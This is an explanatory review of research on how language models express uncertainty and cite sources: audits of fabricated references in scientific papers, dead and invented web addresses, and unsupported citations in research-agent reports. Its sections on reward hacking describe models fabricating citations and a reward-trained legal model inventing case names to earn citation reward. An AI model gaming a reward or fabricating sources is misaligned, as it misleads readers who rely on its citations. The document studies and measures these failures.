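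*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of ratings in this group of studies and shows that an average can hide many unreliable ratings. The researchers had language models write uncertain answers and paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer. Some workers gave 100 to responses that declined to answer, although the instructions said to give 0. The researchers therefore identified workers who followed this instruction and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for each intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 answers had the three valid ratings needed for the final test set.

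The filter kept a quarter of the ratings. It would have kept about two-thirds if all the ratings had followed the same bell curve as those of the trusted workers. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but a filter of this kind also removes ratings from careful readers who understand a phrase in an unusual way. The remaining ratings are therefore better for estimating a typical reading than for measuring disagreement.

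Language models also interpret hedges differently from people. GPT-5 had a root-mean-square error of about 14 to 17 points against the average human ratings in the test set, depending on the prompt. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points, but its training ratings came from the same pool of workers as the test ratings and were filtered the same way, which gave it an advantage. Tao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models' interpretations of hedges depended heavily on their prior beliefs. If a model judge interprets "probably" as 85% when its prior beliefs favor a claim and as 60% when they go against it, a text will seem to separate true claims from false ones better than it does for human readers.

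Even an accurate table of averages can hide disagreement among readers. Suppose 75% of the claims that a model marks "likely" are true, and half of its readers take the word to mean 60% while the others take it to mean 90%. The average reading is calibrated, but every reader is off by 15 percentage points. A word that readers interpret more consistently could reduce this error. The reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that phrases expressing partial certainty are especially risky, since some participants relied on them and others did not.

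*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this disagreement by treating a hedge as a spread of probabilities. Each phrase has an average and a concentration, which is high when readers agree. With an average of 70%, a concentration of 20 gives a standard deviation of 10 points, and a concentration of 2 gives one of 26 points. The system estimates the spread for a model's original answer and corrects the average using past data on which answers were right. It then searches a list for hedges with a similar average and concentration, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit the correction.

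The list of hedges came from repeated ratings by language models rather than people. Its spreads therefore measure disagreement among the models' ratings, which may be quite different from disagreement among readers. The system also preserves the spread of the original answer, so it is not designed to choose wording that readers would interpret more consistently.

Writing "about 75%" avoids the ambiguity of "likely", but Yeh and colleagues note that people have trouble reasoning accurately with numerical probabilities. Neither form shows why a claim is doubtful. A phrase such as "in one trial at a single clinic" gives readers a reason they can check and weigh, but a reward based only on the probability readers finally assign to the claim does not require the model to include that reason.

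## References that do not exist

Fabricated references are the easiest failure of AI-written research text to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, while readers can disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Two groups of researchers have each searched about 2.5 million scientific papers for fabricated references. It is harder to determine whether training teaches models to invent them, and the evidence on that comes from experiments with models at different stages of training.

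### Two audits of published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which archives biomedical journal articles. The researchers looked up each title in two large bibliographic databases and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and corrected titles that software had misread. This left 1.54% of references without a match. The researchers searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a title if they found the paper itself or at least three mentions of it.

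Some real references fail all of these tests, for example because the citing paper translated the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated a fabrication rate for each archive instead of labelling individual references as fabricated. They subtracted the share of references that had no match before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from the share that had none afterwards, and attributed the increase to fabrication. By August 2025, the estimated rate was 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN.

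Zhao, Wang and colleagues' total of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a forecast. Their data ended in August, so they fitted an exponential growth curve and extended it to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of August's estimate of about 12,700, based on a random 10% sample of its recent papers. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged fabricated broadly agreed with the statistical estimate (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*).

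The other audit is *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covers papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, 2026) describes how Topaz and colleagues checked references using their identifiers, the numbers that point to database records. Their software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the printed reference. If the two differed and a series of filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary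 error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong. Of the references it flagged as fabricated, 91% actually were.

The software verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates seem to count references rather than papers, because the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was lower. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives that share as one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, in early 2026.

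Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique had 18 among the 30 that the software checked. The fabricated references all fit the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024, so a reader could not have spotted them without looking them up.

### Why the totals differ

The first total is 36 times the second, although it covers a shorter period. Zhao and colleagues included three archives that Topaz and colleagues did not, but the gap is also large within PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues verified about 39 references per paper, so their rate of 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 equals about one fabrication per 7,600 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is one per 370, about twenty times as high.

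The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, an exclusion noted in *Practical Neurology*. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit also estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabrications the system caught. The 4,046 cases are therefore better understood as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

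Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low. It would be too high if anything else has made references harder to match since 2022, such as more citations of works that databases are slow to index, but the hand checks make a large overestimate unlikely. It could be too low because the researchers left out the 18.2% of references that had no title and accepted references with real titles even if the listed authors were wrong. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), an audit of leading conferences, used a broader definition that also included references with substantially wrong author lists.

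### Whether AI caused the rise

Both groups found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear about then, given the usual delay before publication. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AI literature-search tools may have caused the increase.

Zhao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on timing. Fabrication rates were higher in arXiv subfields where more abstracts looked AI-written (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. But neither group observed how authors found their references. A careless author might use a chatbot to polish the prose and separately copy references from an unreliable source. Topaz and colleagues list other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals the database indexes,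 and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts).

AI is still the most plausible main cause. The increase appeared in four archives that cover very different fields, and models are known to produce such references. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. Paper mills may also use language models, so they are not an entirely separate explanation. Neither audit can show what share of the increase is due to AI.

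The audits count only fabrications that authors and editors failed to remove. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with fabricated references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Readers who look up a fabricated reference may therefore find a listing that seems to confirm it.

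### Fabrication at successive stages of training

Kalai and colleagues doubted that facts seen only once in training explain invented references, and suggested instead that networks store titles unreliably. Later training may also encourage fabrication, because a judge who doesn't open the references can't tell an invented one from a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and methods of analysis published before the models answered any questions.

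The study has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 have no correct reference because the work they ask about doesn't exist. Naboulsi checked this by searching four databases for similar titles and rejecting any candidate that resembled a real work.

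Naboulsi put these questions to three families of open models: two sizes of Tülu 3, which was built from Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2. Each family has a saved version, or checkpoint, from each of four stages: after pretraining, after imitation of example answers, after direct preference optimization, and at release. For Tülu 3, the final stage was RLVR. The twelve checkpoints wrote 43,200 answers without access to search. Software looked up every reference in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search examined those the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated reference, so an answer with no references counted as honest.

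On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at release. Part of the reason is that pretrained models rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the pretrained OLMo 2's answers had a reference, compared with 76.3% at release. Post-trained models therefore fabricate many more references, but the increase doesn't show that each reference they give is less likely to be real.

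Most of the increase in fabricated answers came during the imitation stage. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after imitation and 17 times as high after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final stage. This pattern fits imitation better than reward hacking. A model trained on answers with references learns to write references, whether or not it knows any that fit, and the imitation stage has no reward to hack.

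Fabrication rose at about the same rate on obscure questions as on well-known ones, and more slowly on questions with no answer. Naboulsi had predicted that it would rise most on obscure questions, because they have real answers that the model has probably not memorised. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had specified. Adding three more checkpoints raised this to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

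### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

The strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. Naboulsi asked each question once without further instructions and once with a request for at least two supporting citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers for the original twelve checkpoints and for the larger set:

| Checkpoints | Pretrained models, without → with the request | Post-trained models, without → with the request | Difference between the two changes |
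|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.0% → 0.8% | 34.2% → 73.7% | 47.8 points |
| 15 | 11.9% → 10.1% | 35.2% → 74.9% | 41.5 points |

Fabricated answers from post-trained models increased by similar amounts in both sets, and the increase occurred in all three fields. The decrease in pretrained models was less reliable. In the fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated answers rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as they did in the post-trained models. The other three mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their rates were low because they didn't follow the instruction, not because they cited more accurately.

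Asking for citations might also make a model write more, giving it more room to fabricate. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. Post-trained models gave fabricated answers 45.5% of the time with this prompt, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations, so length doesn't account for the effect.

The number of references explains more of the difference. If each reference had an independent 50% chance of being fabricated, 50% of answers with one reference would contain a fabrication, as would 75% of answers with two. Asking for at least two citations would then increase the share of answers containing a fabrication, even if each reference were as reliable as before. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references in the larger set, the odds ratio between pretrained and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28,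 where 1 would mean no difference.

The size of these effects also depends on a correction to the registered procedure, which accepted every database match as a real reference. A hand check found that only 12 of 20 such matches were right. Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 doubtful matches, and the main figures include the results. Under the original procedure, the 47.8-point difference shrinks to 33.5 points, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length shrinks from 28.4 points to 12.6.

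### Signs of fabrication inside a model

Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to separate true general statements from false ones using the smaller Tülu 3 model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifier's discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.947 on new statements of the same kind but 0.434 on the model's references. A second classifier, trained on some of the model's references, scored 0.886 on references from other questions. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates real references from fabricated ones, but it differs from the information that separates true general statements from false ones.

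Naboulsi points out that this doesn't show that the model has information about which references are fake. The classifier might be responding to the form of a reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, describes a classifier that used only the text of each reference and scored 0.876. It relied mainly on the number of authors, which was lower in fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found that fabricated references in published papers tend to list fewer authors. Naboulsi's score and the 0.876 come from different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but a simple text-based classifier might have done about as well as Naboulsi's.

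In the commercial audit, agreement between models also helped identify real references. Keeping only references that at least three models had given raised the share that existed from 16.5% to 95.6%. Such a filter would probably favour famous papers and discard obscure ones that only one model had learned.

### A judge that counts references

If preference training rewards the appearance of scholarship, a scorer based only on appearance should give higher scores to answers that fabricate more. Naboulsi built such a scorer using four features: the number of references, their formatting, whether their authors looked plausible, and whether their places of publication looked plausible. It did not check whether the references existed. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the pretrained model and one from the released model. It scored the released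 model's answer higher 86% of the time.

Nearly all of this preference came from the number of references, which the judge had learned to favour over how convincing they were. When both answers had the same number of references, it preferred the released model's answer only 51.6% of the time, and most of those pairs were ties.

This shows that a judge could reward post-trained answers for their references, but not that the judges used in real training do. Half of the Tülu 3 answers used to train the scorer were post-trained, and the scorer apparently learned its preferences by telling that half from the rest. If so, the 86% is mainly evidence that post-training changed the two model families in the same way. Testing the reward models that developers use would be more informative.

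### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation for these results: post-trained models are better at following instructions. A model asked for two citations with no way to look them up can comply only by writing what it remembers or inventing something. It would then fabricate references even if training had never rewarded fabrication.

Two findings fit this explanation. Across the twelve checkpoints, 68% of answers to the plain questions had a reference, but only 32% did when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The models therefore also responded to an instruction that pushed the other way. And in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, none of 3,030 responses had a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one, so every fabrication followed a request. (Naboulsi's models often cited works without extra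 instructions because the questions themselves ask for a work or a case.)

The two explanations are hard to separate because training for helpfulness is how models learn to follow instructions. A developer who rewards compliance and never checks the references gives a fabricated pair of citations the same reward as a real pair. That would encourage fabrication even if nobody favoured text that looked scholarly. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example by checking whether references exist when rewarding only one of the models. Naboulsi only compared checkpoints that other people had trained.

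The study has other weaknesses. Naboulsi alone labelled the references used to check the automated procedure. In a hand-labelled sample, 78% of the references that the procedure called fabricated were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabrications. Partway through the study, the language model that did much of the checking became more likely to call references fabricated, although tests found no sign that this distorted the comparison between training stages. The direction of the main effects is therefore more trustworthy than figures such as 56.7%. The study tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading commercial systems.

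### A reward for citing cases

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward they set themselves. The reward increased with the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and citations had the largest weight. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right or whether the cited cases existed.

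The average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Answers also grew from 107 words to 193, but this explains little of the increase, since citation patterns per word rose about sixfold. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model stopped giving a yes or no. The reward for length led it to write up to the length limit, which probably cut off the final line, where the yes or no belonged.

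Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names, eight of them distinct, from a sample of 84 answers, but did not look them up in a case-law database. Some are probably invented or garbled. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Others may be real cases whose names the extraction software shortened; "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*. All 12 passed an automatic check of their form, so training that rewarded citations only for being well-formed would have rewarded every one.

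The experiment shows that a model will cite more when citations earn a reward, even if it becomes much less useful. It doesn't measure how many of the extra citations were fabricated. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once and did not train a comparison model without the citation term in its reward. They propose counting only citations that appear in a case-law database, which would remove the reward for inventing cases but not the reward for adding real but irrelevant ones.

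### Web addresses that never existed

Search gives a system real pages to cite, but some systems write web addresses as ordinary text, so the model can still get an address wrong or make one up.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 addresses from ten systems that had answered the same 100 research questions. A program requested each page. If the request failed, the program checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had ever saved a copy. An address with a saved copy counted as stale, meaning that the page had once existed. An address with no copy counted as hallucinated. By this test, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses had never existed. Results for five of the ten systems were:

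| System | Addresses tested | No archived copy | Archived but now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The test can overcount fabrications because the archive is incomplete. If a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, its address counts as hallucinated. The test can also undercount fabrications, because some websites return a normal-looking page for any address, including an invented one, and the archive may have saved such a page. The invented address would then count as stale, or as live if the site still responds.

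Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as a failure if it blocked their program. But when they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live, so this choice could have hidden very few fabrications. They also concede that gaps in the archive inflate the count. The rates are therefore better treated as estimates that could be too high or too low.

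A system that cites pages it has retrieved will sometimes cite one that has since disappeared, so some of its dead addresses should be stale rather than hallucinated. Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4o, produced about 110 dead addresses in total, none of which had an archived copy. This suggests that the models wrote those addresses without retrieving the pages, although Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

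### Research agents compared with simpler search

Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the web addresses from deep research agents were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% from models that ran a simpler search. This doesn't show that research agents in general fabricate more addresses, because the comparison included only two agents. Google's agent produced nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses, and OpenAI's had a lower hallucination rate than the average for the simpler systems.

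In a fairer comparison, between two systems that use the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.8% with simple search and 13.3% as a research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of addresses it has seen while combining many pages, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea.

The number of addresses matters to a reader as well as the rate. Google's agent gave an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report had about 15 that may never have existed. OpenAI's gave an average of 41, of which one or two may never have existed. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe their successors.

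Rao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with search, on expert questions from 32 fields. There they reported dead addresses without separating stale from hallucinated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of dead addresses ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, so an average across fields can understate the problem in a particular field.

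### A tool that checks links before the reader does

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which applies a similar test to any address and reports whether the page is live, dead but archived, likely hallucinated, or impossible to classify. The models could check the addresses in their answers and replace bad ones before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

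There is reason to doubt that all three models' rates fell below 1%. In a separate breakdown of the results with the tool, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses are classed as likely hallucinated. The tool also failed to classify 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, often because a site blocked automated requests. In a sample of 600 unclassified addresses, 11% were dead. If that share holds for all three models, counting the dead addresses would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. GPT-5.1 would still keep most of its improvement, because it started at 16.0%.

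GPT-5.1 also gave fewer addresses with the tool, about 11 per question compared with 46 in the larger test without it. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping citations rather than correcting them. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still dead.

Checking links takes few resources and doesn't require retraining the model. But a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any working one, and Rao and colleagues did not test whether the new pages contained the claims they were cited for.

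## Real sources that do not support the claim

A program can tell whether a cited page exists, but checking whether the page contains the claim requires reading it. Researchers who audit AI-written reports now use language models for most of that reading. The scores these researchers publish range from near zero to above 90%, partly because the audited systems differ and partly because the audits count different things.

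### How to audit a cited report

Most audits follow the same four steps, with choices at each step that affect the score:

1. **Split the report into claims.** Many audits treat each sentence as one claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, first have a language model decide whether a sentence needs a citation, and skip it if not.
2. **Pair each claim with its citation.** Onweller and colleagues use a program that reads the citation markers in the report's formatting. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had a language model extract each statement with its web address and drop repeats of the same fact from the same page.
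3. **Fetch the page.** The page may have changed since the agent read it, or may block automated requests. Hirsch and colleagues avoid both problems by using the text saved in the agent's own logs.
4. **Judge topic and support.** Many judges answer only yes or no. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) allow five verdicts: supported, partly supported, contradicted, not enough material, and not cited. A page that fails to load therefore doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

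Suppose an audit of 100 citations, each attached to one claim, finds that 98 links open, 92 pages are on the topic and 55 support the claim. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their claims, here 55%. Of the 45 failures, 2 are dead links, 6 lead to pages about something else, and 37 lead to pages on the right topic that don't support the claim. A reader who opened every link but only glanced at the page would catch 8 of the 45.

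**Citation recall** is the share of claims needing a source that have a cited source that supports them. If the same report has another 50 claims that need a source but don't have one, recall is 55 out of 150, or 37%. Deleting the 45 bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 37%.

### Working links and unsupported facts

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, published an audit of 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model ran as an agent with web search, under instructions that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Seven of them scored as follows:

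| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The three open models usually failed to produce a report with valid citations. When they succeeded, 24% to 51% of the citations supported the claims they were attached to.

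Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Onweller and colleagues argue that models which cite more are less accurate, but the pattern doesn't always hold. OpenAI's models cited the most, yet GPT-5.2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 and beat two other Claude models.

Each model may also have answered only 30 questions rather than 130. The share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and several of these percentages are impossible with 130 questions. With only 30 questions, gaps of a few points between models could be chance.

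### Support falls as agents search more

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (such as searches and page fetches) that two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
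| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points, or 79% of its initial value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%. The paper gives the average fall as 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who checked only those would miss this decline.

GPT-5.4 declined unevenly, losing 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 in the final step. Claude's decline is more gradual but less certain. The paper gives no citation counts for these tests, but Claude's percentages at most settings are consistent with 40 to 50 citations. With samples that small, each figure could be off by about 14 points in either direction.

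Onweller and colleagues offer information overload as an explanation, meaning that a model with more sources in view mixes up which fact came from which source. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also write more sentences per citation, which would lower the score because of how the audit pairs sentences with sources.

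### How the audit may undercount support

When a citation follows a run of uncited sentences, the program applies it to all of them. In an invented example, a model writes, "Missed appointments are expensive. Clinics have tried several remedies. Text-message reminders cut them by 38% [3]." The program assigns source 3 to all three sentences. If the source contains only the figure, two of the three sentence-source pairs fail, although many readers would take the citation to cover only the last sentence. But the rule reflects the way models often use one reference for several claims.

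The judge also compares each sentence with one page at a time. If a sentence combines the results of two trials and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail.

For the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of a page. The paper doesn't mention whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, a figure in the results section of a long article would have counted as missing.

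Onweller and colleagues tuned the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Other tests suggest this kind of judging is hard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges on a deliberately difficult set, where only 18.4% of citations supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that an agent that checks each claim in several steps was 27.5 points more accurate than an older checker called SAFE. On other datasets, the agent's remaining disagreements with the labels seemed to come largely from differences in how people had labelled the claims.

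The pairing rule and any shortening of the source text would lower scores, while a judge's errors could raise or lower them, so the figures of 39% to 77% are probably somewhat low. These problems are less likely to explain why one model scored twice as high as another on the same test, unless the models place their citations very differently.

### Why other audits get different figures

Du and colleagues reported much higher scores a year earlier. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, written by specialists in 22 fields. In reports collected in spring 2025, citation accuracy was 90% for Perplexity's research agent, 84% for xAI's, 81% for Google's and 78% for OpenAI's. Claude with ordinary search scored 94%. Rao and colleagues give the benchmark's range as 78% to 94%, but that leaves out one of Perplexity's search models, which scored 39%.

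Citation accuracy is a form of precision, but Du and colleagues calculate it for each task and then average over tasks. Suppose a system writes one report with 2 citations, both supported, and another with 98, half of them supported. Its average is 75%, although only 51% of its citations are supported. The measure also ignores the number of citations, except that a report with none scores zero. GPT-4.1 with search scored 88% with about 4 supported citations per report, while Google's research agent scored 81% with 111.

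Du and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. At those rates, a system whose true precision is 50% would score 52%, so judge errors of that size can't explain the gap between their results and those of Onweller and colleagues. Differences in pairing, in the strictness of the support test and in the systems themselves are more likely causes. No system appears in both audits, so the separate effect of each difference is unknown.

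*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity helped build from its users' requests, measures "citation quality" differently, mainly by whether a report cites the right primary documents. Each of its 100 tasks has about 39 criteria written by experts, of which about 5 concern citations. Criteria carry different numbers of points, and some deduct points for faults. The best system, Perplexity's own agent, earned 64.6% of the available citation points. A report also loses points for not citing an expected document, so this score doesn't mean that 35% of the agent's citations were wrong. Counting all criteria equally raises the agent's score to 75.1%.

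The choice of judge mattered even more. Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% overall when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, so rankings from such a benchmark are safer to use than the percentages.

Citation scores can be far lower when they penalize missing citations. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open research agents "citation integrity" scores of about 5 and 1 out of 100, mainly because they rarely cited sources for their claims. One of the two still scored 58 for factual accuracy, the highest of the three agents tested.

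The rate of unsupported text also depends on whether one counts statements or whole responses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an audit by Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed behavioural calibration). About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of whole responses from the seven models in the audit were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, so if 30% of statements fail independently, 17% of five-statement responses are fully supported.

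Hirsch and colleagues measured citation precision and recall for AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia, on the same 50 English questions. Precision was 87.6% and recall was 64.5%. Someone could accurately report either that most of AI-Q's citations support their claims or that about a third of the claims needing a source lack adequate support.

### Models released since summer 2026

Few audits have checked whether the newest models' citations support their claims, although several recent tests measure related qualities. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. It scored how much of a subject each report covered, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 57%. It did not check whether the cited pages supported the text.

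*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation that passed the word-for-word check for 98% of its claims, Claude Sonnet 5 for 96%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for 63%. A matching quotation makes a claim much easier to check, but a model can still quote a real sentence that doesn't support its claim.

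*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) tested seven research agents on finding papers about how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium and extracting the measurements. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 cited an invented paper in five runs, but the data they extracted matched the reference values only 40% and 37% of the time, respectively. Missed papers may explain part of the shortfall, since even the best agent failed to find about half of the expected references.

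### Where errors enter a research pipeline

Many research systems divide the work among several language model agents. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their contents, a researcher writes notes from those results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open systems of this kind in August 2026 to find out which agent introduces the errors.

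They compared each agent's output only with the material that agent had received. A language model picks out the passages in the input that support a sentence, checks whether those passages have citations, and then checks whether the sentence keeps them. The sentence about text-message reminders could fail in four ways:

- **Hallucination:** the notes give a reduction of 18%, and the agent writes 38%.
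- **Reliance on uncited input:** the notes give 38% without a source, and the agent uses the figure anyway.
- **Uncited output:** the notes give 38% with a source, and the agent drops the source.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence combines findings from two sources, and the agent cites only one.

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake. For each system, the sample covered 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*:

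| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, quoting from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summarising one document | not tested | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summarising several documents | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

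Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. Error rates were much higher when an agent had to combine several sources, which would fit the decline Onweller and colleagues found with more searching. But the agents also ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining sources. AI-Q, for instance, used a small open model as its researcher and a leading model as its orchestrator.

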